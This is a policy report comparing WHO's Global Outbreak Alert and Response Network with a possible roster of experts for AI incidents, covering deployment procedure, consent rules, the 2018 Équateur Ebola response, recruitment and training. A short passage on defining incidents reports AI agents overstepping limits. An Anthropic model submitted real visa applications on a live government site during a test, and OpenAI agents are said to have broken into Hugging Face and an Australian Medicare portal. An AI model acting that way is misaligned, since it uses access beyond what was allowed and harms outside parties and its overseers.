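# GOARN and Deployable International Expert Teams as a Model for AI Incident Assistance

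## What GOARN is and why it is proposed as a model for AI

The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) is a group of more than 310 institutions that lend experts to countries facing a disease outbreak or other public health emergency. The World Health Organization (WHO) has coordinated it since April 2000. Its members include health ministries, national public health institutes, universities, laboratory networks, UN agencies and charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières. When a country asks for help, members offer epidemiologists, laboratory scientists, clinicians and other specialists, who usually work alongside the national health authorities for some weeks.

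Some writers on AI policy now cite WHO's outbreak teams as a model for a roster of technical experts whom a state could call in when an AI system causes serious harm. No such roster exists yet. One version appears in *Breaking the deadlock* (2026), a report by the London policy institute Chatham House on how AI governance might advance after a crisis. The report recommends cross-border rapid-response teams that would help diagnose a threat and keep it from escalating. It cites both WHO's practice in outbreaks and the computer incident response teams that many countries maintain.

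### Why WHO needed a network

National authorities have the basic responsibility for disease surveillance. In 2000, the US congressional auditor GAO described WHO's role as strengthening national capacity and coordinating the international effort, with significant help in the field from American organizations such as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

By then WHO had taken on too much. In *Hot Spots in a Wired World*, an account from inside the agency, Heymann, Rodier and colleagues (2001) recall that after smallpox was eradicated in the late 1970s, WHO turned to other priorities and ended up covering close to 50 health issues. Its member states did not tell it to concentrate on a few again until 1999. Meanwhile, scientists were identifying about one new disease a year.

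The International Health Regulations, the binding rules under which states report and respond to health events that may cross borders, were little help. Under the version in force since 1971, states had to report only plague, cholera and yellow fever, and WHO was expected to wait for a government's official notification before acting. Governments had reasons to keep outbreaks quiet. The 1994 plague in India, and the sometimes exaggerated press coverage of it, contributed to losses of around US$2 billion in trade and tourism. In 1995, an Ebola outbreak in the Congo ran for three months before WHO learned of it, according to Columbia University's *Brief History of WHO*.

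Detection improved first, when WHO and Canada introduced software in 1997 that searches news sites and online discussions for rumours of disease. Between July 1998 and August 2001, WHO verified 578 outbreaks in 132 countries, about fifteen a month, and the software was the first to pick up 56% of them. Many of these outbreaks presumably needed no foreign help, but an agency that hears of fifteen a month will need more responders than one that waits for official notification.

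Before GOARN, many organisations sent outside teams without coordinating them, and no single institution could handle every part of a response, according to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025). On 26–28 April 2000, WHO brought 121 representatives of 67 institutions to Geneva, where they agreed to form the network. Its first large operation began within six months, when 22 partners supplied 120 professional staff to respond to an Ebola outbreak in Uganda.

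GOARN's history is relevant to AI because the network did not have to wait for a strong treaty. It started work under the weak 1971 rules. States adopted the revised regulations only in 2005 and brought them into force in 2007, and further amendments followed in September 2025. WHO's member states did agree in 2001 that WHO could act on unofficial reports of outbreaks, but it still sought a government's consent before mounting a response.

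This is somewhat encouraging for AI. Chatham House expects rapid progress towards global AI governance only once the harm from inaction has become too great, but a voluntary network might be possible sooner. However, AI has no equivalent of WHO, which GOARN's founders could build on. WHO had six regional offices, 141 country offices in less-developed countries and half a century of dealings with health ministries.

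### Three parts and a small average size

GOARN has three components. The partner institutions employ the experts and decide which of them to offer. The Operational Support Team, a group of WHO staff in Geneva and the regional offices, runs the network from day to day. A 21-member Steering Committee governs the network, and its tasks include approving the work plan and admitting new partners, according to GOARN.

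WHO holds one of the 21 seats and the partners hold the other 20. WHO has more influence than this suggests, because it also supplies the secretariat and coordinates operations. It therefore controls most of what happens in the field, though it depends on the partners to supply the people.

*Twenty-four years of response* (Salmon and Effler, 2025) gives the best figures for GOARN's overall scale, drawn from the network's internal database. Between 2000 and 2024, GOARN deployed 3,635 experts to 184 operations in 118 countries, areas and territories. Together, the experts worked about 121,000 days in total.

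Those totals represent a fairly small field presence, an average of roughly 13 people on any given day over the whole period. They work out to about 20 experts per operation and 33 days per expert.

The work was spread very unevenly. Salmon and Effler break down 408 deployments to, from or within WHO's Western Pacific Region, and three emergencies (COVID-19, SARS and the West African Ebola epidemic) account for 221 of them. A permanent staff large enough for the peaks would have sat idle in most years. Borrowing people from institutions that already employ them avoids this problem. The same reasoning would apply to AI if serious incidents also arrive in bursts, but nobody has the data to say whether they will.

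### Notification, assistance, inspection and enforcement

Proposals for international action on AI incidents often run together four jobs that need different powers.

Notification means telling others that something has happened, and it does not include sending anyone to help. The health regulations require states to notify, and most recent activity in AI has also concerned notification. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets reporting deadlines for developers. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that US officials announced plans in September 2026 for an incident line with China. At a meeting a month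 later, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would exchange reports of AI failures and near misses. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that the meeting's hosts set no timetable and did not confirm that the pilot would go ahead.

GOARN's role is to assist affected countries. The country, in consultation with WHO, assesses its situation and decides whether it needs specialists. The specialists work with the country's authorities under agreed terms of reference. They have no right to enter uninvited and no power to give orders, and their job is not to judge whether the government has met its obligations.

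Inspection does involve such a judgment, because an inspector checks whether a state or company is keeping to a rule or a promise. The inspector therefore needs a right of access even when the other side is reluctant. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which verifies that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The call by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), is also a call for inspection.

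Enforcement means using legal power to make someone stop, pay or change what they do. In AI, national governments still hold this power. When xAI's chatbot Grok began producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour in December 2025, Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation and French authorities raided the Paris offices of X. The company then restricted the function only in places where the images were illegal, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

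A team of visiting experts would have added little in that case, because everyone could see what the system was doing. The governments lacked authority over a foreign company. Just Security proposes a "Rapid Response Network" among national AI institutes, with a binding commitment to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours, alongside agreements that would oblige other governments to act within their own legal powers. The name suggests something like GOARN, but the proposal provides for notification and some national enforcement and doesn't include sending experts.

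*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a similar problem. It starts from the premise that countries cannot manage transnational AI crises alone, and calls for joint emergency powers to suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of models and freeze financial flows. Its model is the Emergency Committee under the International Health Regulations. That committee only advises WHO's Director-General on whether an event is an international emergency, and the temporary recommendations that may follow do not bind states, so it is a poor precedent for a power to freeze financial flows.

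Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) recommends that governments separate mandatory reporting of critical incidents, operational collaboration to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. Operational collaboration comes close to assistance, but for cross-border incidents the executive summary mentions national contact points, secure channels and joint exercises, not a travelling team.

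Assistance is best kept separate from inspection and enforcement because governments may otherwise be reluctant to ask for it. Governments that hid outbreaks did so because disclosure was expensive, and they would have been even slower to invite helpers who might also accuse them. With AI, this separation may persuade an affected government to admit a team. But the team would also need a foreign company's records, and the separation gives the company no particular reason to open them. Without inspection powers, the team may learn little. The main doubt about the analogy with GOARN is whether a purely consensual service can work in that situation.

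### What counts as an AI incident, and why a state might need help with one

In this report, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm through misuse, malfunction or action outside its permitted limits.

Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that under the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, developers mostly have to report an incident only if harm has occurred. By their reading, SB 53 treats even the theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage.

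Such rules can miss cases like a recent one involving an Anthropic model. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which the model was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. A definition that requires harm would probably exclude this episode. For a response team, both this episode and the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face are worth understanding early.

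Existing plans for cyberattacks don't cover every AI incident either. Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan* points out that a chatbot can coach someone through making a biological weapon without any breach of a computer's confidentiality, integrity or availability, the properties that cybersecurity protects. A government that sends such a case to its cyber agency may be giving it to people without the right expertise.

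Not every incident needs an international response. Gomez and colleagues applied a set of escalation criteria to ten incidents. Five required international coordination, three required none, and two fell into a middle category, called an alert, which warrants capacity support or information sharing. We cannot estimate from ten hand-picked cases how often states would request a team. But the results do suggest that demand for help is separate from severity, since an incident can fall short of an international emergency and still exceed what one government can analyse.

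States may need outside help with an AI incident for two reasons. First, few employ people who can examine an advanced model. Just Security lists AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test such systems, in six countries and the European Union. Even allowing for those it omits, most of WHO's 194 member states have none. Second, a company in another country often holds the evidence, as happened when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare portal.

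### Questions for a designer

Anyone setting up a roster of experts for AI incidents has to decide who requests help, who responds, who pays, who grants access and how quickly all this must happen. GOARN has an answer to each question that works in practice, but not all of its answers apply to AI.

In an outbreak, the affected government requests help, usually because patients have appeared in its hospitals. A government may have no such sign of an AI incident. Gomez and Machado observe in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems and were discovered only through intelligence work and journalism. A roster of experts that waits for requests therefore depends on someone else first notifying the government.

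Chatham House thinks the most feasible start is a set of teams from the AI institutes of allied countries, which already trust one another, share intelligence and have agreements with developers. This is probably right about feasibility, but the teams would first serve the countries that need help least, whereas any WHO member state can turn to GOARN. A designer has to decide early whether the roster will serve only these allies or any country that needs help, because other countries may not trust responders who come from the allied group.

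GOARN's partners keep paying the salaries of the people they lend and arrange cover for their usual work. The burden on each partner is modest because there are hundreds of them. It would be greater for AI institutes, because there are only a handful and the absence of each person they sent would be noticeable.

Access is harder for an AI team to get than for a GOARN team. A health ministry can let a visiting epidemiologist into its own hospitals and laboratories, where the patients and samples are. The government of a country harmed by an AI system can offer its damaged computers and witnesses, but the developer usually holds the logs and weights, and the law of the developer's home state governs them. Chatham House acknowledges that private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. An AI team may therefore need consent from two governments and a company,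 while a GOARN team needs it from one government.

Heymann and colleagues wrote in 2001 that WHO's investigators were prepared to reach an outbreak within 24 hours, and in Uganda they did. Under the European code, a developer has two days just to report a disruption of critical infrastructure. For the most urgent events, such as stolen weights or a model that its developer no longer controls, Gomez and colleagues want escalation before anyone has confirmed harm, because intervention can help only for a short time. A roster that needs a week to agree on terms would arrive too late to help.

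## How GOARN sends a team, from alert to debriefing

GOARN's operations manual (version 3.5, 2020) divides a mission into about a dozen steps. WHO staff record an event and alert the partner institutions. If the affected country wants help, the Operational Support Team sends every partner a request for assistance. Partners nominate people and send their CVs and available dates. Specialists review the nominations, and WHO's office in the country clears the people it wants. Those experts sign a contract, travel, attend a briefing and work in the field under WHO and the national authorities. At the end, they write a report and join a debriefing, and the Operational Support Team closes the operation.

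The procedure changes little in later documents. In October 2023, WHO's handbook for its staff still referred them to version 3.5 for details. *IOA Network Session* (Loi, 2025), a presentation by GOARN's operations manager, condenses the procedure into five steps (event, alert, request, offer, deployment) in the same order.

### From an event to a request

When WHO hears of an event from a source other than the government concerned, it asks that government to confirm it. States must acknowledge the request and supply any public health information they have within 24 hours. In 2022, 66% of replies arrived in 24 to 48 hours, according to a briefing by the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO, 2023). Read literally, this means about two thirds missed the deadline. A day or more can therefore pass before anyone considers sending a team.

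WHO staff then assess the risk and use the result to decide whether to alert the partners. An alert lets the focal points, who handle requests inside each partner institution, start working out whom they could spare, without committing the institution to send anyone.

National health authorities request help through WHO, which can be slow even when a government is willing. A ministry has to judge what its own people can handle in the first days of an outbreak, when it knows least about how far the disease has spread. Someone must also turn a general request into specific posts, with tasks, qualifications and dates, so that partners know which staff to offer.

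### What WHO may offer and what a state may refuse

WHO and its partners can prepare without the affected state's agreement, but they do not send experts into a country without it. WHO's constitution, which is older than GOARN, lets the organization give emergency aid only when a government has requested or accepted it.

The International Health Regulations apply the rule to outbreaks in two articles. Article 10 covers reports that a state has not yet confirmed. If an event may amount to an international emergency, WHO must offer to help the state assess it, and the offer can include sending international experts to support an on-site assessment. Article 13 covers the response. If a state asks for help, WHO must provide guidance and assistance, including a team of experts in the country if necessary. Once WHO has declared an international emergency, it may offer further assistance but still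 cannot impose it.

A state may refuse any of these offers, and it may first ask WHO for the information behind them. If it refuses an offer under Article 10, WHO can tell other states what it knows, provided the danger is large enough to justify that. This may be a threat to a government worried about trade and travel. States agreed to these articles two years after China delayed admitting a WHO team during SARS, but they still gave WHO no right to enter a country without its consent.

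A state may refuse all foreign experts, but it must still report serious events and answer WHO's queries.

Under the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, WHO's support to a state still depends on the state's request or its acceptance of an offer. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) sets out the new text, which requires each state to have a national authority that coordinates how it carries out the Regulations. The text also creates a "pandemic emergency" category for the gravest events, and Article 13 now covers access to medicines and other health products in much more detail. The text keeps the statement that states have a sovereign right to make and apply their own health laws. WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, also describes WHO as supporting countries' response efforts at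 their request.

The amended text, in force since September 2025, applies to 182 of the 196 states bound by the Regulations. The older text, which still applies to the rest, contains the same consent rule.

Potential lenders also have some discretion. *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), by the health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, lists support for WHO-coordinated responses among states' duties, but only "when possible" and on request. An outbreak mission therefore needs both the host and the lenders to agree, because the Regulations don't require either to take part.

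National response teams also wait for an invitation. When Ebola was spreading in eastern Congo and Uganda in May 2026, the UK government's *UK steps up support to stop spread of Ebola in eastern DRC* (2026) described the UK's rapid support team as ready to deploy if either country's government, WHO or another response partner asked for it.

### Choosing the experts

Once a request is out, the focal point in each partner institution circulates it to staff and picks suitable people based on criteria that include the job's technical requirements, language and expected length. The Operational Support Team wants offers submitted through GOARN's online platform, not by email. This probably saves time, since reviewers can compare candidates in one place.

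Accounts differ on who makes the final choice of expert. In the 2020 manual, the WHO country office clears candidates after a technical review. In Loi's presentation, the requesting country's authorities select the expert. Both can be true if the country office consults the ministry before it clears a name, which seems likely. Either way, the state can turn down a particular person after it has accepted the mission. This could matter a great deal for AI, where a government may want a team but not one with staff from a rival state's security institute.

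Delays build up at this stage because several people have to agree on each candidate. In *Important information on Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) Missions* (2018), WHO tells volunteers that many factors affect the decision and asks them to be patient. According to Loi, only those selected receive confirmation. The others may not know whether to keep their dates free, and a good candidate can take other work while waiting.

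Mission length is another constraint. In 2018, WHO said missions typically lasted four to six weeks, and in 2023 it said four to eight. Affected countries often prefer longer missions because newcomers need time to learn the local situation, but the home institution must agree to any extension.

WHO also borrows experts to support the emergency teams at its headquarters in Geneva. The incident manager or a department director there approves each person, and contracts normally last no more than 60 days. The affected country doesn't have to issue a visa, so these postings should be easier to arrange, but they can't replace work that has to be done on site, such as examining patients or talking to their neighbours.

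### Contract, fieldwork and return

A selected expert signs a short-term consultant contract with WHO for a nominal one US dollar. WHO pays for travel and daily expenses, but no salary. The contract brings the expert under WHO's insurance and the UN's security system, so it must be in place before the expert travels. The UK Public Health Rapid Support Team, a small group of outbreak specialists, deploys mostly through GOARN. Carmichael's guidance for its members, *GOARN Deployments*, warns them not to travel without the contract in place.

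Before leaving, the expert needs a medical check, two online security courses and clearance from the UN's security department. Most of this doesn't depend on the particular outbreak, so an expert can finish much of it in advance. But the host country can issue visas only after it knows who is coming. A government that has agreed to a mission can still delay it at this stage, perhaps without meaning to.

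On arrival, the experts attend a briefing on security and the state of the outbreak. The health ministry leads the response, and WHO's representative or team leader supervises the experts. During the mission, they follow the WHO office's procedures, which take priority over their usual employer's.

This arrangement can be uncomfortable if the ministry and the employer want different things. Carmichael tells UK staff to get their own director's approval before they accept a change of task or location. The rule keeps them from ending up in work for which they have no training or support. It also prevents a local team leader from reassigning them immediately, which may cause delays when the outbreak moves.

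At the end of the mission, the expert writes a report, which the incident manager in the country clears before it goes to the Operational Support Team. Home institutions also agree to let their staff attend debriefings and reviews. Clearance presumably catches errors and protects patients, but it also gives the incident manager a say over a document that may criticise the manager's own response. To learn from its failures, a roster should collect some comments separately, for example in a debriefing that the incident manager does not attend.

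The Operational Support Team makes the administrative decision to close an operation. An individual expert's mission can end long before the outbreak does, and another expert then takes over. WHO prefers these rotations to overlap so that the departing expert can hand over to the replacement.

### Confidential, restricted and public information

GOARN classifies its information as confidential, restricted or public. Confidential information stays with the small group that needs it to assess an event. Restricted information goes to the partner institutions so that they can prepare and offer help, but they should not publish it.

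A document's classification affects how many people can help, because the network's hundreds of institutions can't offer experts for an outbreak they don't know about. But each focal point passes the request on to colleagues, so a restricted message may reach thousands of people within a day.

States care about confidentiality because early information can be wrong and costly. Airlines may cancel flights over a suspected case that turns out to be malaria. Article 11 of the Regulations therefore generally stops WHO from passing a state's own reports to other states until certain conditions apply, such as a declared emergency, confirmed international spread or evidence that control measures are unlikely to succeed. A government that trusts this protection has less reason to wait for certainty before reporting.

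During and after a mission, experts need clearance from the incident managers in the country, WHO headquarters and the Operational Support Team before they publish scientific papers on their work. The health ministry, WHO and GOARN's partners can usually read the mission reports.

Carmichael instructs members of the UK team to check in with the team daily and to send it their own situation reports, in addition to those they write for WHO. This is sensible for their safety, but it means that a body run partly by the British government receives regular accounts from inside another country's emergency. A host country may accept this during an Ebola outbreak but object if the reports describe a weakness in its power grid.

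Restricted messages also leak. In May 2018, WHO sent partners a restricted call for candidates to work on an Ebola outbreak, and a nearly identical text, WHO (2018), appeared on a public website of the Portuguese Red Cross. The leak probably did no harm, because the government had already announced the outbreak. The people running an AI roster should still assume that anything they send to a few hundred institutions will become public, and their requests should omit technical details that could help an attacker.

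### Ebola in Équateur province, May 2018

That call was part of the response to the Democratic Republic of the Congo's ninth Ebola outbreak. The outbreak began around Ikoko Impenge, a village with no road access or telephone coverage, according to *Ebola virus disease outbreak in Equateur Province, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2018), an assessment by ECDC, the European Union's disease agency.

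The table compares the first responders' work with the steps GOARN took. Most dates come from WHO's *Ebola Outbreak Response in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2018), a briefing for member states. The staff numbers come from two WHO notices, one reposted in Avian Flu Diary's *WHO DRC Ebola Update* (2018) and the other published in early June as *Ebola virus disease* (2018).

| Date (2018) | Government, WHO and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) | GOARN |
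|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Provincial officials report 21 suspected cases, including 17 deaths | |
| 5 May | A ministry team visits the site with WHO and MSF and takes samples | |
| 8 May | Two samples test positive and the government declares an outbreak; WHO releases US$1 million | Partners receive an alert |
| 10 May | WHO headquarters sends its first staff | |
| 11 May | MSF treats patients in Bikoro, the nearest town | WHO asks partners for candidates, before any formal request |
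| 15 May | | WHO's timeline records "Partner support requested" |
| 16 May | A mobile laboratory starts testing and vaccines arrive | |
| 21 May | Vaccination starts; WHO has deployed 123 people | 15 partner experts are in the process of deploying |
| 28 May | | Three experts from the UK team arrive |
| 2 June | The last confirmed patient falls ill | |
| 4 June | WHO has deployed 171 experts in total | 27 of the 171 come from partners |
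| 24 July | The outbreak officially ends | |

The preliminary call of 11 May shows how GOARN can start preparing a team before a ministry asks for help, without breaking the consent rule. WHO invited partners to submit CVs as they would for a normal request, and said it would let them know if the ministry asked for assistance. If the entry for 15 May refers to the formal request, the early call saved about four days, a modest gain that took almost no extra work. An AI roster could also call for CVs as soon as it has a credible report.

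WHO's notices give the numbers of experts but not the day the first one from a GOARN partner arrived. WHO statements reposted in mid-May in Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *WHO concerned as one Ebola case confirmed in urban area* (2018) described GOARN's support as still to come, so the first arrival was probably in the second half of the month. The earliest arrival that can be dated with any confidence is the UK team's, which came 20 days after the government declared the outbreak and 17 days after the call for candidates.

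Around 22 May the UK government described the deployment as imminent, but visas and logistics held the UK team's experts up until 27 May, according to *Packing for Ebola* (Anders, 2018). The team itself was ready, with a notice period of 48 hours according to *Ebola Outbreak* (2018), an announcement by the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), which helps run it.

Some of this waiting was probably useful, because an expert who arrives sooner helps only if somebody can house them and give them work. Hilary Bower, one of the three, told Anders that sending too many people into such an area at once produces "less assistance and more chaos". There were few places to sleep, and travel depended on a limited number of helicopters.

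WHO's own employees moved much faster. Some were with the ministry team on 5 May, and others left headquarters within two days of the declaration. They already had contracts, and WHO did not need another employer's permission to send them. The partners' experts reinforced them and made up about 16% of the people WHO had deployed by 4 June. A new roster without permanent staff would copy the slower part of this system. For an AI incident that develops over hours, it would need at least a few people it could send without another employer's permission.

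It's hard to tell how much GOARN contributed to ending the outbreak. WHO counted 49 confirmed or probable cases on 21 May and 50 on 3 June. Some cases changed category in between, but most of the known infections had clearly happened before the UK team landed. By 4 June, 1,199 people had received the vaccine, and the last confirmed patient had already fallen ill. But more than 800 contacts of patients were still under observation at the end of May. The UK experts had come to support this kind of follow-up, without which a missed case could have started another chain of infection.

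WHO's *Équateur, Democratic Republic of the Congo, May-July 2018* (2018) records that the outbreak ended on 24 July. By convention, an Ebola outbreak is over only after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest incubation period. This is a favourable example because the government reported quickly, wanted help and had dealt with Ebola eight times before. A far larger epidemic began in the east of the country a week after this one ended.

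### Usual failures and how to spot them

Vague requests are hard to avoid early on. The call of May 2018 listed nine kinds of expert, from field epidemiologists to a social anthropologist, for work over the next three months. WHO did not specify how many of each it wanted or where they would go. This was reasonable for a preliminary call but would be a poor basis for choosing between two epidemiologists. A request may be too vague if it lists professions but not tasks, or if team members change roles soon after arriving. Some changes are healthy, though, and Bower considered flexibility essential because the ministry's needs may differ from what a visitor expected.

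Vague requests can lead to offers that don't match the need, but partners also make poor offers in reply to clear requests. WHO's 2018 notice asks candidates to show in their CVs how they meet each criterion, and tells those who don't meet an essential one not to apply, presumably because too many such people had applied before. If technical reviewers can accept only a few of many offers, the roster may be weaker than the number of volunteers suggests.

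When clearance is slow, experts who have a place on a team wait for a contract or visa. Their employers have already arranged cover, and the weeks they promised are running out. The best way to find the cause is to log the date of every handover, from the request to arrival in the field. For the UK team, such a log would have shown delays from visas and logistics rather than from a shortage of people. Roster managers can't control visas, but they could agree a fast procedure with likely host countries in advance and have experts complete medical checks and security training between emergencies.

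Language requirements limit the pool of available experts. The 2018 call made fluent French essential, which must have excluded many otherwise qualified people. Signs of this problem include posts that stay open while technically suitable candidates wait, and a small group of experts who go on one mission after another. Loi lists wider linguistic reach among the aims of GOARN's training.

Many people in rural Équateur speak Lingala or another local language at home, so even fluent French is of limited use there. The response relied on local people for much of the direct contact with families. WHO trained community workers in Mbandaka, the provincial capital, and they visited more than 10,000 households there between 25 May and 1 June. A visiting epidemiologist could help analyse the resulting data but would have struggled to make those visits alone.

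## How the pool of experts is recruited, trained and paid for

GOARN admits institutions, not individual experts. Each institution must be not-for-profit and have staff or other resources that would help in an outbreak.

This rule excludes private companies. GOARN can probably manage without them, because public bodies, universities and charities employ most of the people it needs. The rule would be much harder to keep in a network for AI incidents, because AI developers employ many of the people who best understand advanced models.

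### Partners and their focal points

GOARN's Steering Committee accepted ProMED, an outbreak-reporting service, as a partner in June 2018, according to ISID's *ProMED joins WHO’S Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN)*. But under the 2020 operations manual, GOARN's manager usually decides on new partners, so the committee may often only confirm the choice.

The network has grown from the 67 institutions at its founding meeting to more than 390, according to WHO's *Closing health workforce gaps for emergency response* (2026). GOARN's website gives an older figure of over 310. The number of partners is a poor measure of how many experts are available, because a single partner can be one hospital in Tokyo or the whole Pasteur Network, which links 32 institutes in 25 countries. The Pasteur Network joined in January 2026, although many of its members already belonged to GOARN.

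An institution with an inattentive focal point may offer no experts, however good its staff are. *Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) focal point engagement meeting* (Iwasaki, Salmon and colleagues, 2024) describes a November 2022 meeting at which focal points in Japan discussed this problem. Focal points have to find suitable colleagues and persuade managers to release them. Some Australian focal points pass on requests by instant message and keep an informal list of willing experts, according to a meeting report in the Western Pacific Surveillance and Response Journal (2024).

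Japan has set up a national centre to coordinate its 19 partners and help run a mailing list of more than 200 experts. *Japan's contribution to strengthening global health emergency workforce capacity* (Matsuzawa, Takagi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Japanese partners made 147 offers between January 2020 and May 2025, and 50 people went on missions. A roster manager who needs one expert may therefore want about three offers, even from a country that prepares its candidates well.

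### What each side pays

Partners pay the experts' salaries and the cost of covering for absent staff, while WHO pays only for travel, living expenses and basic insurance. This is a very good deal for WHO, which doesn't have to pay anyone between emergencies. If an expert costs an employer US$100,000 a year, the roughly 121,000 person-days that GOARN's experts worked up to the end of 2024 would represent about US$33 million in salaries, or some US$1.3 million a year for the whole network. The salary figure is an assumption and the total leaves out the cost of cover, but no plausible salary would make the sum large by the standards of international organizations.

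Employers also benefit from the training their staff receive. *Opportunities and aspirations* (Kim and Tak, 2025), an article on South Korea's part in the network, describes a public health officer who took GOARN's simulation course in 2018, applied the training in the national response to COVID-19 and then taught newly hired investigators. In a 2022 survey of partners, discussed below, 75% gave training as a reason for taking part in GOARN and 64% gave deployments.

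Under this arrangement, WHO can't order anyone to deploy. Hospitals and health agencies can keep their staff if there is an emergency at home, and in a pandemic nearly all of them face one at the same time.

It also favours institutions with money and people to spare. Of the 408 deployments to, from or within the Western Pacific Region in Salmon and Effler's figures, Malaysia, China, Bangladesh, Nigeria, Egypt and Jordan together supplied only 26. The Philippines supplied 39, but all of them came from WHO's own regional office in Manila. A ministry with three epidemiologists can hardly send one abroad for a month at its own expense, though the cost of lending staff is unlikely to be the only reason for the low numbers. Training and language matter too, and African institutions may lend mainly within Africa.

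Self-employed experts have no employer to keep paying them while they are deployed. Some can join through professional networks. One such network, built around an Australian master's course in applied epidemiology, provided 30 of the 408 deployments, more than any university. These networks presumably don't employ most of their members, who must therefore find an employer willing to release them or go without pay.

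Australia has tried paying to fill this kind of gap. During COVID-19, countries asked for experts for longer than the usual four to eight weeks, and the Australian government's Indo-Pacific Centre for Health Security supplemented the incomes of Australians who could not otherwise have gone. *Beyond deployments* (Salmon, Christopherson and Williams, 2024) reports that no other GOARN partner did this. The centre also funded two posts in WHO's regional offices to recruit and support partners. After February 2020, the officer in the Western Pacific helped 21 institutions join. Some would probably have joined anyway, but two salaried recruiters cost little compared with a standing team of responders.

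### Training in teamwork

GOARN expects experts to have already learned their technical skills from their employers and professional courses. Its own training mainly covers working with strangers. A laboratory scientist may have to explain an uncertain result to an epidemiologist from another country and a local official, none of whom share a first language. If they misunderstand each other, even good laboratory work is of little use.

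Some evidence suggests that preparation for international deployment is a weakness. *GOARN training* (Lisson, Allen and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which epidemiologists sent to emergencies reported trouble communicating, working in multicultural teams and establishing their role. Trainees can finish a course in field epidemiology without working in an international emergency.

The first GOARN course, in 2005, consisted of classroom teaching. In 2011, a seven-day course built around an imaginary outbreak replaced it, but GOARN ran this only four times by 2015 because it was expensive and the West African Ebola epidemic took up the people and money it needed. In 2016, the partners agreed on the present system, which *Training for outbreak response through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Christensen, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail.

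| Level | Format | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Open online courses at the learner's own pace | Basic preparation, some of it compulsory before a mission |
| Tier 1.5 | Workshop of one or two days | Introduction to international outbreak work |
| Tier 2 | Five-day simulation with competitive entry | Practice in a mixed team under pressure |
| Tier 3 | Specialised course for experienced responders | Leadership in a crisis |

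The Tier 2 simulation is set in a fictional South-East Asian country during the first six weeks of an outbreak of unknown cause. Three teams, each with a mix of professions, have to divide up the work, interview people, analyse data and recommend control measures while political pressure grows. The trainers play the other parts and can add new events during the exercise.

Mantel, Vasoo and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario-based outbreak response training*, describe the version held in New Delhi in 2022, mostly from the trainees' point of view. Their team had eight members from six countries, and only three had worked abroad in an emergency. The trainers gave them no timetable. Each day ended with a discussion of the outbreak and of how the team was getting on. The team had no animal health specialist, so members had to get advice through their own contacts. Real teams often have such gaps,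 because their make-up depends on who is free.

Between 2016 and 2019, GOARN offered 144 places on six courses and received more than 900 applications. Applicants need a letter from their institution supporting future deployment, and selectors consider how likely each person is to go on a mission. This is a sensible way to ration places on an expensive course, though it probably favours people whose employers already lend staff.

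GOARN has considered letting partners run the simulation themselves. Christensen and colleagues explain that this is difficult because no single institution has experts in all the professions involved. They suggest that several partners from one country or region could run it together.

Japan has many capable doctors who don't feel ready for international work. Takuya Adachi and Yayoi Murano, two doctors at Toshima Hospital in Tokyo, write in the Western Pacific Surveillance and Response Journal that these doctors usually work in small Japanese-speaking teams and have little chance to practise in another language. In 2022 their hospital set up a three-year fellowship that combines clinical work at home with study and several months abroad for a charity. The fellowship had taken two fellows by the time they wrote, so at that rate it won't add many people to the pool, but it gives some idea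 of how long it takes to prepare a good specialist to be useful abroad.

It is uncertain whether any of this training improves the response to an outbreak. Trainees like the courses, and those who wrote about the New Delhi simulation found it realistic. But in 2021 GOARN was still looking for ways to link training to later deployments, and even that link would only show that graduates go on missions. To find out whether they do better work, GOARN would have to compare how trained and untrained experts perform in the field.

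### Thirteen people on an average day

GOARN averaged about 13 experts in the field at once from 28 April 2000 to the end of 2024. This is its total person-days divided by the 9,013 days in that period.

The CDC, the US public health agency, gives a much lower total of "over 10,000 person-days" for 3,500 deployments. That would be about three days per deployment instead of 33. The figure is probably a mistake, because three days is barely enough time to arrive and be briefed. A planner who relied on it would underestimate the work by a factor of twelve.

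The average of 13 is no use for deciding how many people to have ready, because the need varies so much. In Salmon and Effler's regional data, operations that began in 2003 account for 78 of the region's deployments, all for SARS, while those that began in 2006 account for one. No operations in the data began in 2001, 2002, 2007 or 2011.

If the 78 SARS deployments also lasted 33 days each, they totaled nearly 2,600 person-days. A permanent team of 13 would have needed almost 200 days to do that much work, but WHO declared SARS contained less than four months after its first global alert. The team would therefore have been too small even if it had worked every day and had no duties elsewhere. Three years later, most of its members would have had no work in the region.

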